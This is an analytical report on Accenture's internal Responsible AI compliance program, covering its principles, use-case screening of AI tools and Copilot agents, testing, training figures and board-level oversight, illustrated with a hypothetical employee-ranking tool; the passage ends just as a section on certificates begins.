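# Accenture's internal responsible AI compliance program

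## What the program is, where it came from and who runs it

Accenture is a consulting and technology services company that advises businesses and governments, builds technology for them and runs parts of their operations. Accenture's *Fact Sheet* lists about 814,000 people, more than 9,000 clients and revenue of $74.2 billion for fiscal 2026, which ended on 31 August 2026. The company sells AI work to its clients and also uses AI in its own business.

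"Responsible AI" is the common business term for building, buying and using AI while identifying and managing legal risks and risks to people and the company. Accenture has a Responsible AI compliance program ("the program"). Almost all public information about it comes from Accenture or its executives. Outsiders have had more reason to care how well the program works since September 2026, when Anthropic, a leading AI developer, chose Accenture to evaluate the safety of its AI (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*).

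A compliance program is how a company gets its people to follow a set of rules. It needs written rules, people responsible for them, checks, training, and a way to report problems to senior management. Large companies commonly have one for bribery. Accenture's bribery rules are typical. Employees may not give or accept bribes, they need approval before they offer a public official a gift, anyone can take a concern to a helpline, and a violation can end in dismissal. Data privacy programs work similarly. *Notice of Annual General Meeting of Shareholders* (2025), Accenture's proxy statement (the document a listed company sends shareholders before their annual meeting), describes yearly privacy and security training for everyone, extra training for people in data-sensitive roles, and outside assessors who test the company's defences.

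AI is harder to handle this way than bribery, because most people know roughly what a bribe is. Someone has to judge whether a tool that ranks job applicants is fair enough to use, and then make a new judgment for the next tool.

### From a paragraph in the Code to a company-wide program

Accenture dates its commitment to responsible AI to 2017, and a release from that year supports that date. On 20 December 2017, Accenture (2017) announced a new version of its Code of Business Ethics, which applies to all staff. Most of the announcement was about the code's format, including a chatbot to help employees navigate the rules. One sentence covered AI governance, describing a new section that pledged AI systems that are "secure, transparent and explainable".

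The pledge is still in Accenture's *Code of Business Ethics* (2025), in a four-sentence paragraph. Accenture takes responsibility there for the design, monitoring and performance of the AI it deploys in its own organization. It promises to keep a human at the center, to have a governance framework, and to develop systems that people can audit and explain. An older, undated edition, signed by Pierre Nanterme, the chief executive in 2017, has the same four sentences word for word. Accenture has since revised the paragraph just above to mention third parties' data, but it kept its wording on AI the same, even though generative AI (systems that write text or make images) and the program itself both arrived between the two editions.

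The Code gives the program its force. It binds every director, officer and employee, along with outside parties who act on Accenture's behalf, and people can lose their jobs for violating it. But it's hard to see how an individual employee would violate the AI paragraph, which describes what "we" do without assigning anyone a specific duty. An employee could easily break a rule six pages earlier, which prohibits using third-party web services for Accenture or client work without approval. On a plain reading, that rule also covers pasting a client's figures into a public chatbot, which probably makes it the more useful AI rule of the two.

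The company-wide program came later. In a release of 14 May 2024, Accenture (2024) dated the program to 2022 and said it aims to track where and for what purpose the company uses AI, rate and reduce the risks, and monitor systems after they go into use. This is the company's own account, given two years later. The business school IMD gives the same year, but its wording is too close to Accenture's to count as separate confirmation.

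Arnab Chakraborty, the executive whose appointment Accenture announced in that 2024 release, has given a slightly different chronology. In an undated interview with the analyst firm HFS Research, he put the start "3 years back", before generative AI, with a framework for assessing the risks of traditional AI. He also said that Accenture wrote its AI policy and standards before the draft of the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission published in April 2021. If he remembers correctly, the policy is older than the program, and the two accounts are consistent if Accenture wrote its rules first and extended them across the company in 2022. That sequence is a plausible guess, which a dated copy of the original policy could confirm or rule out.

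Accenture announced Chakraborty's appointment as its first chief responsible AI officer on 14 May 2024, the day it took effect. He had already had a long career in the company's data and AI business. The announcement's headline was about helping clients scale generative AI, and most of what Accenture announced alongside the appointment was also for clients: advice on policies and risk assessments, managed services to monitor their AI, and training for their boards. Further down, Accenture cited its internal program as evidence that it "has led by example".

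### The seven principles

Accenture lists seven principles for the program in its proxy statement and explains each in a line or two in an undated case study on its website. The middle column below paraphrases those explanations. The last column is an assessment of how anyone could tell that an AI use case (one AI system used for one purpose) had failed.

| Principle | What it asks for | What would count as failing |
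|---|---|---|
| Human by design | Work out how the AI affects people and manage those effects | No record of whom the system affects or how |
| Fairness | Treat all groups equitably and act against bias | A gap between groups above some limit, once Accenture sets a limit |
| Transparency, explainability and accuracy | Disclose the use of AI; make sure everyone can understand and evaluate its outputs and decisions | An undisclosed use, which is easy to test for; "everyone can understand" is much harder |
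| Safety | Look for possible problems and act to reduce harm on deployment | No evaluation at all; a thin one might still pass |
| Accountability | Document who has which role and responsibility across the company | A missing document, or a role with nobody in it |
| Compliance, data privacy and cybersecurity | Obey the law, secure AI against attack, protect personal data | A legal violation, a successful attack or a leak |
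| Sustainability | Consider the effect on the planet and take steps to reduce it | Almost nothing, since any thought and any step would do |

Disclosure is the most testable item in the table, because Accenture either told the applicant that software ranked the applications or didn't. The legal principle is also testable, because legislators and courts have defined what counts as a violation.

Fairness can't be tested until someone at Accenture chooses how to measure it and the largest gap the company will accept. Without those choices, two honest reviewers could disagree about the same tool. Suppose a tool puts forward 20 of every 100 men who apply for a job and 12 of every 100 women. If "equitably" means equal selection rates, the tool fails. If it means the tool should be equally good at spotting strong candidates in both groups, the tool might pass, but you can't determine that from the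 selection rates alone.

The third principle includes accuracy in its name, but its explanation covers only disclosure and understanding, not how often a system should be right. This gap is surprising because Accenture's own case study mentions hallucinations (confident false statements by an AI system) among the dangers.

The sustainability requirement is at the opposite extreme from disclosure. It sets no figure for energy or emissions, so it's hard to imagine an AI project that fails it. A team could meet it by spending five minutes on a model's electricity use and then picking a slightly smaller model.

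A reader can't tell from the seven principles alone whether Accenture would approve or refuse a given use of AI. But principles are usually general, and Accenture concedes in the case study that they would not have been enough on their own. Limits and measures belong in the standards beneath the principles and in the screening and testing that apply those standards.

### What the program covers

Accenture says the principles apply to its internal AI systems and to its work with clients, partners and suppliers. It has much more control over some of these than others. It can decide not to use AI to sort its own job applicants, for example. With a client's system, it can advise or refuse the work, but the client makes the final decision. It has leverage over suppliers as a buyer, and the case study mentions standards for purchasing AI.

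Accenture applies this wide scope to its *principles*, but neither the proxy statement nor the case study establishes whether every client project goes through the same screening as an internal tool. This report covers the internal part of the program, where Accenture makes the decisions and can't blame anyone else if they go wrong. The boundary is somewhat blurry. A recruiting tool from an outside vendor is both an internal system and a supplier's product, and an employee who drafts a client's report with an AI assistant is using an internal tool on client work.

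Accenture also describes the program's reach by headcount. Chakraborty told HFS Research that the program covered 750,000 employees, and in a 2025 interview, Leaders' *Responsible AI*, he put the number at more than 779,000. Both figures are the size of the whole workforce at the time. They mean that the rules apply to everyone, but they don't measure how many AI systems the program has reviewed. Measuring that would require the number of AI use cases Accenture has recorded and the share it has screened.

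### Who answers for it

Accenture told shareholders in December 2025 that the program "has CEO sponsorship". A corporate sponsor is a senior person who lends a project authority and helps it get money and attention, but doesn't usually run it, so Julie Sweet, the chief executive, presumably doesn't review AI use cases herself.

Chakraborty told HFS Research that he has "the privilege of sponsoring" Accenture's own responsible AI effort, so the program has at least two sponsors. In the same interview, he said that his post is in the Data and AI practice, which serves clients, and that the company had asked him to build the role out as "a business focus". His official biography on MWC Barcelona's speaker page, *Arnab Chakraborty*, lists his duties as strategy, "market-leading capabilities", meetings with clients' top executives, technology partnerships and research partnerships, but does not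 include running an internal compliance program.

There are good reasons to want a compliance head outside the business that sells the product, since the job sometimes requires telling colleagues to stop. Accenture also sells what it learns from the program. Amazon's *Accenture and AWS Collaborate to Help Organizations Scale Adoption of AI Responsibly*, an August 2024 announcement, presents a client product that draws on it. An executive who holds the program up to clients as a model would find it awkward to report that it was going badly. The case for the current arrangement is that the Data and AI practice has the people who understand the systems, and that someone with the chief executive's direct backing may get further than a compliance lawyer. The worry may also be misplaced if Chakraborty is the public face of the program and somebody else makes the decisions.

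Accenture has not said publicly who runs the program. Its case study mentions an "internal multi-disciplinary program team" but gives no names or departments. Patrick Rowe, the chief compliance officer, co-signs the introduction to the 2025 Code. His office could reasonably run the program, since Accenture bases it on the Code and calls it a compliance program, but neither the Code nor the proxy statement confirms this. Joel Unruch, the general counsel, oversees the company's wider system for managing business risks. Under that system, one or more members of the global management committee are responsible for each priority risk, but Accenture doesn't name the member responsible for AI.

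Two other executives have similar-sounding titles, but neither is described as running the program. According to IMD, Lan Guan became chief AI officer, a separate post from Chakraborty's, in late 2023. Ali Shah, formerly head of technology policy at the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, has a senior role in Accenture's responsible AI work. His IAPP profile, *Ali Shah*, describes him as helping both Accenture and its clients.

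Accenture tells shareholders that its chief information security officer is among the managers who report to directors on cybersecurity, but it says only that "management" reports to them on AI. Ryan Whelan, Accenture's global head of cyber intelligence, said in August 2026 that "there needs to be a responsible executive" for AI risk in every organization (Alspach, 2026, *Every Company Now Needs An AI Risk Officer*). He wanted boards to ask whether they had someone whose specific job was to look at that risk daily. Accenture may well have such a person. Its accountability principle requires it to document roles, which it can do without publishing them. To judge from outside, though, a reader would need to know who heads the program, whom the head reports to, and whether the head can block a use case that a business unit wants.

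It is unclear whether Chakraborty is still in his post. He told HFS Research that responsible AI leadership should not be a "plus-one" to another role: "It is the job." He has since taken on another role. A university speaker biography, Lucy Institute's *RISE AI Conference*, describes him as newly leading a data and AI joint venture between Accenture and Telstra, the Australian telecoms company, while keeping the responsible AI title. MWC Barcelona lists him as the venture's co-chief executive and says he moved from Chicago to Melbourne. The latest dated article to give him the responsible AI title is Lichtenberg (2025), *Accenture exec gets real on transformation*, published on 16 December 2025. As of early December 2026, there is no public confirmation that he remains in the post or sign of a successor.

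## How AI uses are screened, tested and monitored

Accenture has given two accounts of how it applies the principles. Its case study lists four elements of the program, and Chakraborty gave HFS Research five steps that he said the company had learned from running it. The first four steps match the four elements. The table's last column is an outside judgment about what would convince a sceptical reader that each step had happened.

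| Chakraborty's step | What Accenture reports having done | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Set standards | Raised leaders' awareness; set up a governance structure; adopted principles, a policy and standards | The dated policy and standards, with the approver's name |
| Find out what AI is in use and how risky it is | Made a preliminary risk assessment; reviewed regulation and enforcement; created screening and assessment processes | One inventory with an owner, purpose and risk rating for every use case, plus the finished assessments |
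| Test it | Set standards for buying AI; built controls into systems and processes; developed testing tools and training by role | Results against limits that someone set beforehand, including failures and retests |
| Monitor it | Started quality assurance, checks on whether the program works, and checks on use cases after deployment | Dated readings and alerts, with the action that followed |
| Weigh its effects on the workforce, energy use, security and privacy | No separate element | A written decision on each effect |

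Accenture has since renamed the four elements but left these descriptions unchanged. They record what the company set up, not what came of it.

To illustrate the steps with a hypothetical case, suppose a business unit at Accenture wants software that ranks employees for openings on client projects. The software would use their skills, availability, past performance ratings and how quickly they answer staffing requests to produce a ranked list for a staffing manager.

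### Setting the standards

Chakraborty advises writing standards before the law requires them. The difficult choice is how specific to make them. A useful standard for the ranking tool would specify whether software may use performance ratings to assign work. Companies often stop at general principles. Accenture's *From compliance to confidence*, a 2024 report for clients, draws on a survey of 1,000 companies, of which 70% had principles for responsible AI but only 54% had translated them into policies.

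According to the same report, Chakraborty oversaw the program in 2024, with the chief executive and the general counsel as sponsors. The case study and the proxy statement do not identify who headed it. Chakraborty also oversaw the program's steering committee, together with the general counsel, the chief technology officer and the head of Data and AI. A team from legal, security, IT, procurement, human resources and other areas designed the program. Chakraborty has since taken a job in Australia, and it is unclear whether he still oversees the program.

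These documents establish that the seven principles apply to the ranking tool and that human resources helped design the process. They don't specify whether the tool may use performance ratings or who would own it.

### Finding the AI and rating its risk

Chakraborty's test for an inventory is to ask what AI the company is running. A company that gets "5 different answers" doesn't keep good track of its AI. Accenture's 2024 release describes a program that tracks where and why the company uses AI, but gives no count of those uses, and the case study doesn't mention an inventory.

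Inventories tend to miss AI that the company didn't knowingly buy, such as a ranking feature that a supplier adds to existing staffing software, or tools that employees find themselves. Accenture (2026) reported that 24% of UK workers find their own AI tools. That figure is for UK workers in general, not Accenture's staff, but Accenture employs many technologists, who probably do the same.

Risk screening is the next step, a short check to decide which use cases need a full assessment. If Accenture sets the threshold too low, reviewers will spend their time on low-risk tools such as spelling checkers, but if it sets the threshold too high, the ranking tool will get through without a proper review. *From compliance to confidence* describes a risk-based approach in line with the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, and says that Accenture first spent "significant time" defining higher-risk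 uses. Over about a year, the company screened "thousands of AI use cases" and completed detailed risk assessments. This is the best public evidence that the screening happens on a large scale, though it is the company's own statement.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that allocates work "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics", and AI that monitors or evaluates workers' performance. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give an example of high-risk AI that is very close to the ranking tool, in which a law firm's software scores associates on billing hours, turnaround times and responsiveness to email, then uses the score to allocate client matters.

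Under the draft, a tool that assigned work only by availability, location or a required professional accreditation would generally fall outside this category, but one that also used performance ratings and response times would fall within it. Having a manager approve the list doesn't change that, because the European Commission classifies a system by its intended purpose. The exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks doesn't cover systems that profile people, and a ranking based on employees' behaviour almost certainly involves profiling.

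Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, describe the guidelines as "not strictly binding" but expect them to influence regulators. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a July 2026 amendment moved the start of the duties for this kind of high-risk system from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties will apply to systems already on the market by then only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. A ranking tool launched in 2026 and left unchanged could therefore stay outside them for years. Discrimination and data protection law would still apply, but oversight of the tool would otherwise depend largely on Accenture's own screening.

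If Accenture's screening follows the Act as closely as the company suggests, the ranking tool should get a full assessment. But *From compliance to confidence* doesn't include the list of higher-risk uses, so this is an inference.

### Extending the framework to generative AI and agents

Accenture built its first risk framework for traditional AI, such as a model that predicts one thing from a fixed set of inputs. When generative AI arrived, Chakraborty's method was to keep the framework and "uplift" it, which he called "a lighter lift" than starting from nothing. The company would revise its principles, risk assessment and tests to cover the new dangers he named, including confident false answers, bias absorbed from internet data, and leaks of private data. It would then send a first group of pilots through the revised process and apply the lessons to the hundreds of use cases that followed.

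That seems right for a tool with one purpose. It's less convincing for a general assistant, because the company screens use cases and an assistant has no fixed use. An employee can ask the same chatbot to summarize a meeting and then to rank colleagues. If the company approved the assistant as a single use case, nobody has screened its use for ranking colleagues.

AI agents, which can carry out tasks as well as answer questions, make this problem bigger. *From AI to Agentic* (Gilbert, Adney and colleagues, 2026), a slide deck by Microsoft and Accenture staff, describes in some detail how Accenture screens ready-made agents in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. Microsoft completes a risk questionnaire, and Accenture makes its own evaluation. The agent then takes one of two routes.

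- **Fast track:** the agent stays within Microsoft 365 data and the user's existing permissions, takes no actions for the user, and does much the same things as the core assistant. Microsoft's Researcher and Analyst agents took this route.
- **Detailed review:** the agent acts for the user, handles sensitive personal data such as voice, connects to outside data, relies on services Accenture hasn't approved, or brings in a new model. Security, legal and responsible AI staff review it "as applicable".

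These criteria are much more specific than anything in the case study, and they make sense as protection against leaks and unwanted actions. But they classify agents mostly by what they can access rather than by what they are used for, as the EU Act does. An agent that reads a spreadsheet of performance ratings and suggests who should get a project could meet the fast-track conditions and still be high-risk under the Act.

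Accenture handles agents that employees build themselves differently. It checks the platform rather than each agent, lets employees create agents freely, and holds responsible AI reviews only for "specific Agent types". Gilbert and colleagues count 28,947 of these agents, made with a no-code tool called Agent Builder, among 200,000 licensed staff, or about one for every seven people. The agents had 34,456 active users in total, so most are probably small personal helpers, and reviewing each one by hand would make little sense.

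The slides don't list the types. The system could work well if they include "evaluates or ranks colleagues". Otherwise, a staffing manager could build a crude version of the ranking tool in an afternoon without any reviewer seeing it. Splitting the job between two agents wouldn't change the tool's legal status under the Commission's draft, which treats linked agents as one system when they serve a high-risk purpose together.

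### Testing before launch

Chakraborty said testing should cover bias, explainability and transparency, and "cannot just be a questionnaire-based assessment". Microsoft's questionnaire is compatible with that standard as long as no high-risk tool is deployed based on the questionnaire alone. It is an early sorting step, and riskier agents get a fuller review.

Testing the ranking tool can reveal bias that a form asking "Have you considered bias?" could miss, even if the answer was an honest yes. Suppose the tool ranks 800 full-time and 200 part-time employees, and the top 100 get the best projects. In a trial run, the top 100 includes 92 full-timers (11.5% of them) and 8 part-timers (4%). The testers then remove response speed from the inputs and run the ranking again, and the top 100 now includes 83 full-timers (about 10.4%) and 17 part-timers (8.5%). Most of the gap came from response speed,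 probably because part-timers don't answer messages on their days off.

Someone still has to decide whether the remaining gap is acceptable. Accenture wrote years ago in *Developing a Federal AI Standards Engagement Plan*, a submission to the US standards agency NIST, that "there is no one definition of fairness". The company's early fairness tool used two of the 21 definitions listed in one paper. Neither the case study nor *From compliance to confidence* identifies the fairness measure that the internal program uses or the largest gap it allows.

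Testing for some kinds of bias also requires sensitive data. Accenture can't check whether the tool disadvantages disabled employees without knowing who is disabled, and European privacy law tightly restricts such data. The legal permission to use it for detecting bias used to cover only developers of high-risk systems. The July amendment, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extended that permission to companies that use these systems, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. Orrick points out that the change doesn't require anyone to run the test.

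Microsoft's *Accenture champions responsible AI, gains faster time to market* (2025) describes a platform on which Accenture's developers check whether answers stick to the source material, compare outputs with reference data, and simulate attacks. The platform was used for client projects, with more than 75 use cases deployed and over 16 in full production. This is evidence that Accenture can test AI properly, but it doesn't show that internal tools go through the same tests.

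If Accenture bought the ranking tool instead of building it, the testers might not be able to inspect how it works. Accenture would then have to rely heavily on its purchasing standards, for example by requiring the vendor to share test results and give notice before changing the model. Only 43% of the surveyed companies that acquire AI models had strong purchasing checks. Accenture reports having standards for buying AI, but the case study doesn't include their terms.

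### Monitoring after launch

Chakraborty's fourth step is to watch for drift, where an AI system gets worse without anyone changing it, and to intervene as soon as it appears. For example, the ranking tool might learn from projects that needed one set of skills, and then clients might start asking for another.

Accenture provides less evidence of monitoring than of screening. The case study mentions checks on use cases after deployment, and Accenture's *Sustainability* page for fiscal 2025 lists monitoring as part of the program. But *From compliance to confidence* does not list monitoring among the program's key elements. This is odd because the report presents Accenture as an example of the third of four stages of maturity, which it defines as including continuous monitoring. A note adds that the example companies have achieved "major elements" of their stage, so monitoring may have been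 unfinished in 2024.

The public numbers on Copilot are about adoption. Among licensed staff, 89% used it monthly, and 97% reported finishing tasks faster. The slides have no figures for errors, complaints or agents withdrawn. That's understandable in a talk about getting people to use the product, but monitoring should produce those figures. Accenture sets a tougher standard for its clients in *How Public Safety Leaders Can Build Trust in AI Agents*, which describes trustworthiness as what an agentic system "can measure and prove about itself on a continuous basis".

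For the ranking tool, monitoring could mean repeating the part-time comparison every quarter and recording how often managers depart from the list. If managers pick the top name 98% of the time, they are deciding very little, even though the Code promises to keep humans at the center. Accenture's documents state that some check should follow deployment, but they don't specify how often it happens, what result would trigger a new assessment, or who receives the alert.

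### Effects on the workforce, energy, security and privacy

Chakraborty said that organizations often miss the fifth step. At Accenture, other programs cover parts of it. The company's data protection programs require privacy reviews, and a tool that tracks how quickly employees answer messages should get one. Security staff take part in the detailed review of Copilot agents. In fiscal 2025, Accenture also built a calculator that measures the emissions and cost of generative AI. This gives the company figures to use in applying its vague sustainability principle, which still doesn't set a limit.

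The public account of the program is least developed on workforce effects. The case study lists workforce displacement among AI's dangers but describes no method for assessing it. For the ranking tool, the effect on employees' careers might be the most serious one. According to the Commission's draft, complex or visible assignments can lead to promotion, while repetitive ones can prevent it. People who get good projects earn good ratings, and the tool would then give them more good projects. A bias test at launch wouldn't catch that, so someone would have to follow the same employees for a few years to see whose careers stalled.

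### The missing figures and the power to refuse

The count of "thousands" of screened use cases measures effort. To judge whether the screening changes anything, a reader would also need to know how many use cases Accenture flagged, changed and refused. If it had screened 5,000, for example, flagging 400, changing 150 and refusing 10 would suggest that the screening works, while flagging only 3 would make it look like a formality. Few refusals wouldn't by themselves show that the screening is ineffective, since teams may fix or drop weak proposals before they are refused.

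*From compliance to confidence*, the case study and the fiscal 2025 page don't give any of these figures or an exact total. They also don't define the risk tiers or the thresholds between them. The two routes for Copilot agents are the closest public equivalent to a set of tiers, but they cover only one family of products.

None of these documents identifies who can stop a deployment. Reviews do seem to cause delays, since Gilbert and colleagues report that some Microsoft agents were still waiting for internal review before Accenture would enable them. In the same slides, they credit Microsoft's early-access program with speeding up approvals "in many cases" and list staying ahead of competitors among its benefits, so there is also pressure to move quickly. If a reviewer from human resources objected to the ranking tool and the business unit still wanted it, the steering committee would be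 the obvious body to settle the dispute, but Accenture doesn't say in these documents whether the committee could overrule the unit.

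## How staff are trained and what the board is told

Accenture can screen an AI use only if somebody submits it. Employees who build an agent that ranks colleagues have to recognize that it needs review, and Accenture relies on training to teach them this.

### Three layers of training

The broadest training is the annual Ethics & Compliance course, which is mandatory for everyone and includes a component on responsible AI. According to Accenture's *360° Value Report 2025* (2025), the requirement extends to part-time employees and contractors. Participants must also attest that they understand the Code of Business Ethics and the relevant policies.

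The same course covers harassment, deepfakes and the protection of information, and Accenture doesn't publish how much of it is about AI. The company does say that a related mandatory video on deepfakes, described in its December 2024 proxy statement (Accenture, 2024), lasts five minutes.

The second layer is responsible AI content inside other AI courses. This content is probably in Technology Quotient, Accenture's continuing curriculum in technology skills, which added material on AI agents in fiscal 2025. Accenture says its AI learning programs focus on using new tools "equitably, sustainably and without bias", but it doesn't say which of these courses are compulsory.

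Accenture told shareholders in December 2025 that its most in-depth training is for employees "most directly involved with the development and deployment of AI". The company called this training mandatory in its case study, and said in 2024 that 30,000 people were in it, about 4% of the workforce. Most people at Accenture don't build AI, so the low share isn't a fault in itself.

The 30,000 trainees are better compared with the 57,000 data and AI practitioners that Accenture counted at the end of fiscal 2024. Even if all the trainees came from that group, nearly half of the practitioners did not receive the specialist training, though some may have had jobs that didn't require it. The number of practitioners rose to about 77,000 a year later, but there is no newer figure for trainees, and a copy of the case study saved in 2026 no longer includes the 30,000 figure.

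It has also become harder to decide who needs the specialist training. Julie Sweet, the chief executive, told analysts in October 2026 that "AI is now embedded across all of our work" (Fairfield, 2026, *Accenture CEO*). She was talking mainly about client demand, but AI is also spreading inside the company, where many employees now build their own agents. If building an agent counts as developing AI, thousands more people may need the specialist training. Otherwise, employees who build agents without an individual review may have had only the general courses to prepare them.

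### What the training figures measure

In fiscal 2025, 98% of Accenture's people completed the ethics course, including everyone on the global management committee. The company had about 779,000 people at the end of that year, so if 98% is a rounded figure, as seems likely, between about 11,700 and 19,500 people did not complete it.

Some of those people were probably new or on leave. Where they work matters more than how many there are. If they were scattered across the company, this would be routine, but 200 of them in the team that buys staffing software would be a problem. Accenture gives the rate for "Accenture people", which may leave out contractors, even though they also have to take the course.

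The 98% is also a rate for the whole course. Accenture reports separately that 99% of the managers and other staff required to take its anticorruption module completed it. It publishes no completion rate for the responsible AI component or for the specialist training, where a shortfall would do the most damage.

Accenture's largest AI training figure is for the fundamentals of generative AI, which over 550,000 people, or about 71% of the workforce, had completed by 31 August 2025. This training prepares people to use the technology and sell work based on it. They have a strong incentive to take it, because the company was "exiting" people it saw no viable way to reskill (Fortune, 2025). The course may well include a good lesson on privacy or bias, but completing it isn't evidence that someone knows the responsible AI program's rules. The 47 million hours of training that Accenture delivered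 in fiscal 2025, about 60 per person, aren't evidence of this either, because the figure has no breakdown for responsible AI.

A more basic limit is that completion rates count everyone who finished a course, including employees who clicked through the slides during a meeting and didn't learn when to ask for a review.

Accenture could test whether a lesson changes what staff do by searching for agents that rank or evaluate colleagues and checking how many their makers had submitted for review. Suppose it found 200 such agents before adding a lesson on the subject, 40 of them submitted, and another 200 the following year, 130 of them submitted. The rise from 20% to 65% would be decent evidence that the lesson worked, although a new warning in the software might explain part of it. If the share stayed at 20%, the lesson would have failed, even if 98% of staff had completed it.

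Accenture's periodic Conduct Counts survey asks employees about behavior at work and how comfortable they feel raising concerns. The company also uses trainee feedback to evaluate its courses. It hasn't published any results about AI from the survey or the feedback.

### The European duty on AI literacy

Accenture's 2025 proxy statement describes its training as "embedding AI literacy". "AI literacy" is also a legal term in the EU AI Act. In the version adopted in 2024, Article 4 requires companies that supply or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that their staff and others who operate the systems on their behalf have sufficient AI literacy. Companies must consider what those people already know, the setting in which they will use the AI, and the people it will affect. The duty took effect in February 2025.

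Accenture's layered training fits that version of the article fairly well, because people closer to the systems get more training and contractors must take the general course. It fits less well for a staffing manager who uses the ranking tool but didn't build it. That manager needs to know what the tool's scores mean and when to distrust them, which a general course for the whole workforce can't teach.

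The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to lift this duty from companies and have governments encourage AI literacy instead. Anyone checking Accenture's legal compliance should therefore use the article as amended in July 2026, and treat the 2024 wording only as a standard for judging the training.

### From management to the Audit Committee and the board

Management reports on the program to the Audit Committee, a group of independent directors who also oversee the company's accounts, legal compliance and internal audit. The committee then updates the full board, which sometimes hears from management directly.

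Accenture tells shareholders that the committee receives reports on AI, including the program, "at least annually and more frequently as applicable". The minimum for cybersecurity and data privacy is twice a year. The committee met nine times in fiscal 2025, so one meeting could satisfy the minimum for AI, though the committee may well have discussed AI more often.

The committee also hears about AI through its quarterly updates on company-wide risk, which include developments in IT security and data protection. One recent topic was how AI security governance is evolving. Such an update would probably cover a leak of performance ratings from the ranking tool, but probably not the tool's unfairness to part-time staff, because that isn't a security problem.

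The difference is greater for incidents. Accenture has protocols for escalating cybersecurity incidents above a set threshold and, where appropriate, reporting them promptly to the board. It describes no equivalent for AI. Suppose the committee gets its AI report every January, and in February the ranking tool starts ranking part-timers lower. The directors might not hear about it for eleven months unless a manager decided to tell them sooner. The committee that oversees pay, culture and people might notice the problem first, since it monitors risks to the workforce. The Audit Committee discusses risk assessment with the heads of the other committees at least once a year.

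The Audit Committee had five members in December 2025, three of whom qualified as financial experts under US securities rules. That experience is useful for asking whether a control works or a review is late. Murthy Renduchintala, formerly Intel's chief engineering officer, has the most obvious technical background. One of the five, Jaime Ardila, left the board in January 2026.

### The general counsel and the combined chair and chief executive

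The quarterly updates come from Accenture's enterprise risk management program, its system for assessing risks to the whole company. Each year, the company surveys leaders from all its markets and services, then ranks the risks by how much harm they could do, how likely they are, and how well existing measures contain them. A committee of managers reviews the results with the Audit Committee every quarter.

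The general counsel, who runs this system and reports to Sweet, also sponsored the program in 2024. The general counsel therefore helped lead the program while overseeing how the company judged its own handling of AI risk. Someone who knows the program that well can raise problems quickly, but the overlap also gives directors a reason to want evidence from someone with no stake in the program.

Sweet, Accenture's chair and chief executive, also sponsors the program. Shareholders reappointed Sweet as a director on 28 January 2026, according to Accenture's meeting summary (2026), and the company still listed Sweet in both posts after fiscal 2026 ended.

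The board's reasons for combining the posts include Sweet's knowledge of the company and its industry, the value of unified leadership, and the strength of the independent directors. The board also argues that someone in both posts is "uniquely positioned to identify and inform the Board of emerging risks". Accenture gave the same reasons a year earlier in almost identical words.

The argument about risk is reasonable for outside threats, such as a new kind of cyberattack, which a chief executive may well see before anyone else on the board. It's weaker for failures in the company's own program, because Sweet would be telling the board that a program Sweet sponsors had gone wrong, and the managers who report on AI ultimately work for Sweet.

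The board has safeguards against this. Nine of the ten directors are independent, and Sweet sits on none of the committees. Arun Sarin, the independent lead director, approves the board's agenda and checks that directors get enough information. The independent directors met without management four times in fiscal 2025. However, Accenture ordinarily invites all directors to committee meetings, apart from a few reserved sessions, so Sweet may be present when the Audit Committee discusses the program.

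### What changed between the 2024 and 2025 proxy statements

| Subject | December 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Board's yearly risk review | Specific discussions of generative and responsible AI during the year | AI joins the standing list of subjects |
| Audit Committee's role | The board "formalized" oversight that the committee already had | The committee's oversight includes AI |
| Minimum reporting on AI | Once a year | Once a year |
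| Description of the program | Four elements in detail, including testing tools and checks on whether the program works | Six short headings, with no mention of testing; names the seven principles |
| Chief responsible AI officer | Announces the first appointment | Leaves the post out of its account of the program |
| Training | The ethics course and deeper training for those most involved with AI | Adds responsible AI content in other AI courses |

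Putting AI on the standing list is an improvement, because the board no longer needs a special reason to discuss it. But the description of the program became less specific. In 2024, Accenture told shareholders that the program included "monitoring capabilities for compliance program effectiveness", the closest either statement came to describing a check on the program itself. In 2025, the company reduced this to "monitoring". It may only have been shortening the text, since the fuller description is still in the case study.

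In its section on security training, Accenture wrote in 2024 that all its people "complete" the annual courses. In 2025 it made a small edit, writing more precisely that they "are required to complete" them.

Accenture published both statements in mid-December, so the next one is probably weeks away. That statement would be worth checking for a higher yearly minimum for AI and for the identity of the person who gives the report.

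### What directors would need to see

Counts of screened uses and trained staff can't tell a director whether the program works. Four other kinds of information would help much more:

- **Incidents:** what went wrong, who was affected, and whether the system had passed its review beforehand. Several failures among approved systems would suggest that the reviews miss things.
- **Refused uses:** what reviewers turned down or sent back, and whether a business unit got the decision reversed.
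- **Overdue reviews:** how late they are and how risky the systems are. One late review of the ranking tool matters more than thirty late reviews of meeting summarizers.
- **Audit findings:** what somebody outside the program found when they checked a sample of its records, and which problems Accenture hasn't yet fixed.

Accenture does not specify in either proxy statement that the committee sees any of these four kinds of information. It describes the reports only as covering "AI-related matters", the program and "related risk exposures", so they could contain all four or just a short presentation on principles.

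Accenture gives more detail about its anticorruption program. In fiscal 2025, it continued to work with outside lawyers to review how effective the program was and where it could improve. It reports no similar review of the Responsible AI program, although the Audit Committee oversees internal audit and could presumably ask for one.

Companies rarely publish what their directors read, so the lack of detail is only weak evidence that the committee doesn't get this information. But Accenture could list the kinds of AI information the committee receives without revealing what is in the reports. It already names recent topics from the committee's cybersecurity updates.

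## What outsiders can check

Clients, shareholders and job applicants have to judge Accenture's Responsible AI program from certificates, ratings, press reports and court records, whereas the company's directors can ask for an audit. No independent assessment of the program itself appears to be public, so most of the outside evidence is about something else, such as data security or the company's general ethics. The lack of a public assessment isn't a sign that the program is failing, because few companies publish one for their own use of AI.

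### Certificates

The best outside evidence concerns information security. BSI, a British certification body, lists Accenture as certified since April 2013 to ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. The certificate runs until April 2028 and covers dozens of sites, from Chicago to Bangalore. Accenture also reports on its website that it holds a certificate for ISO 27701, which covers privacy, and that it received a top-tier result when BSI assessed it against a US cybersecurity framework.

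The last column of the table applies each certificate to the hypothetical ranking tool.

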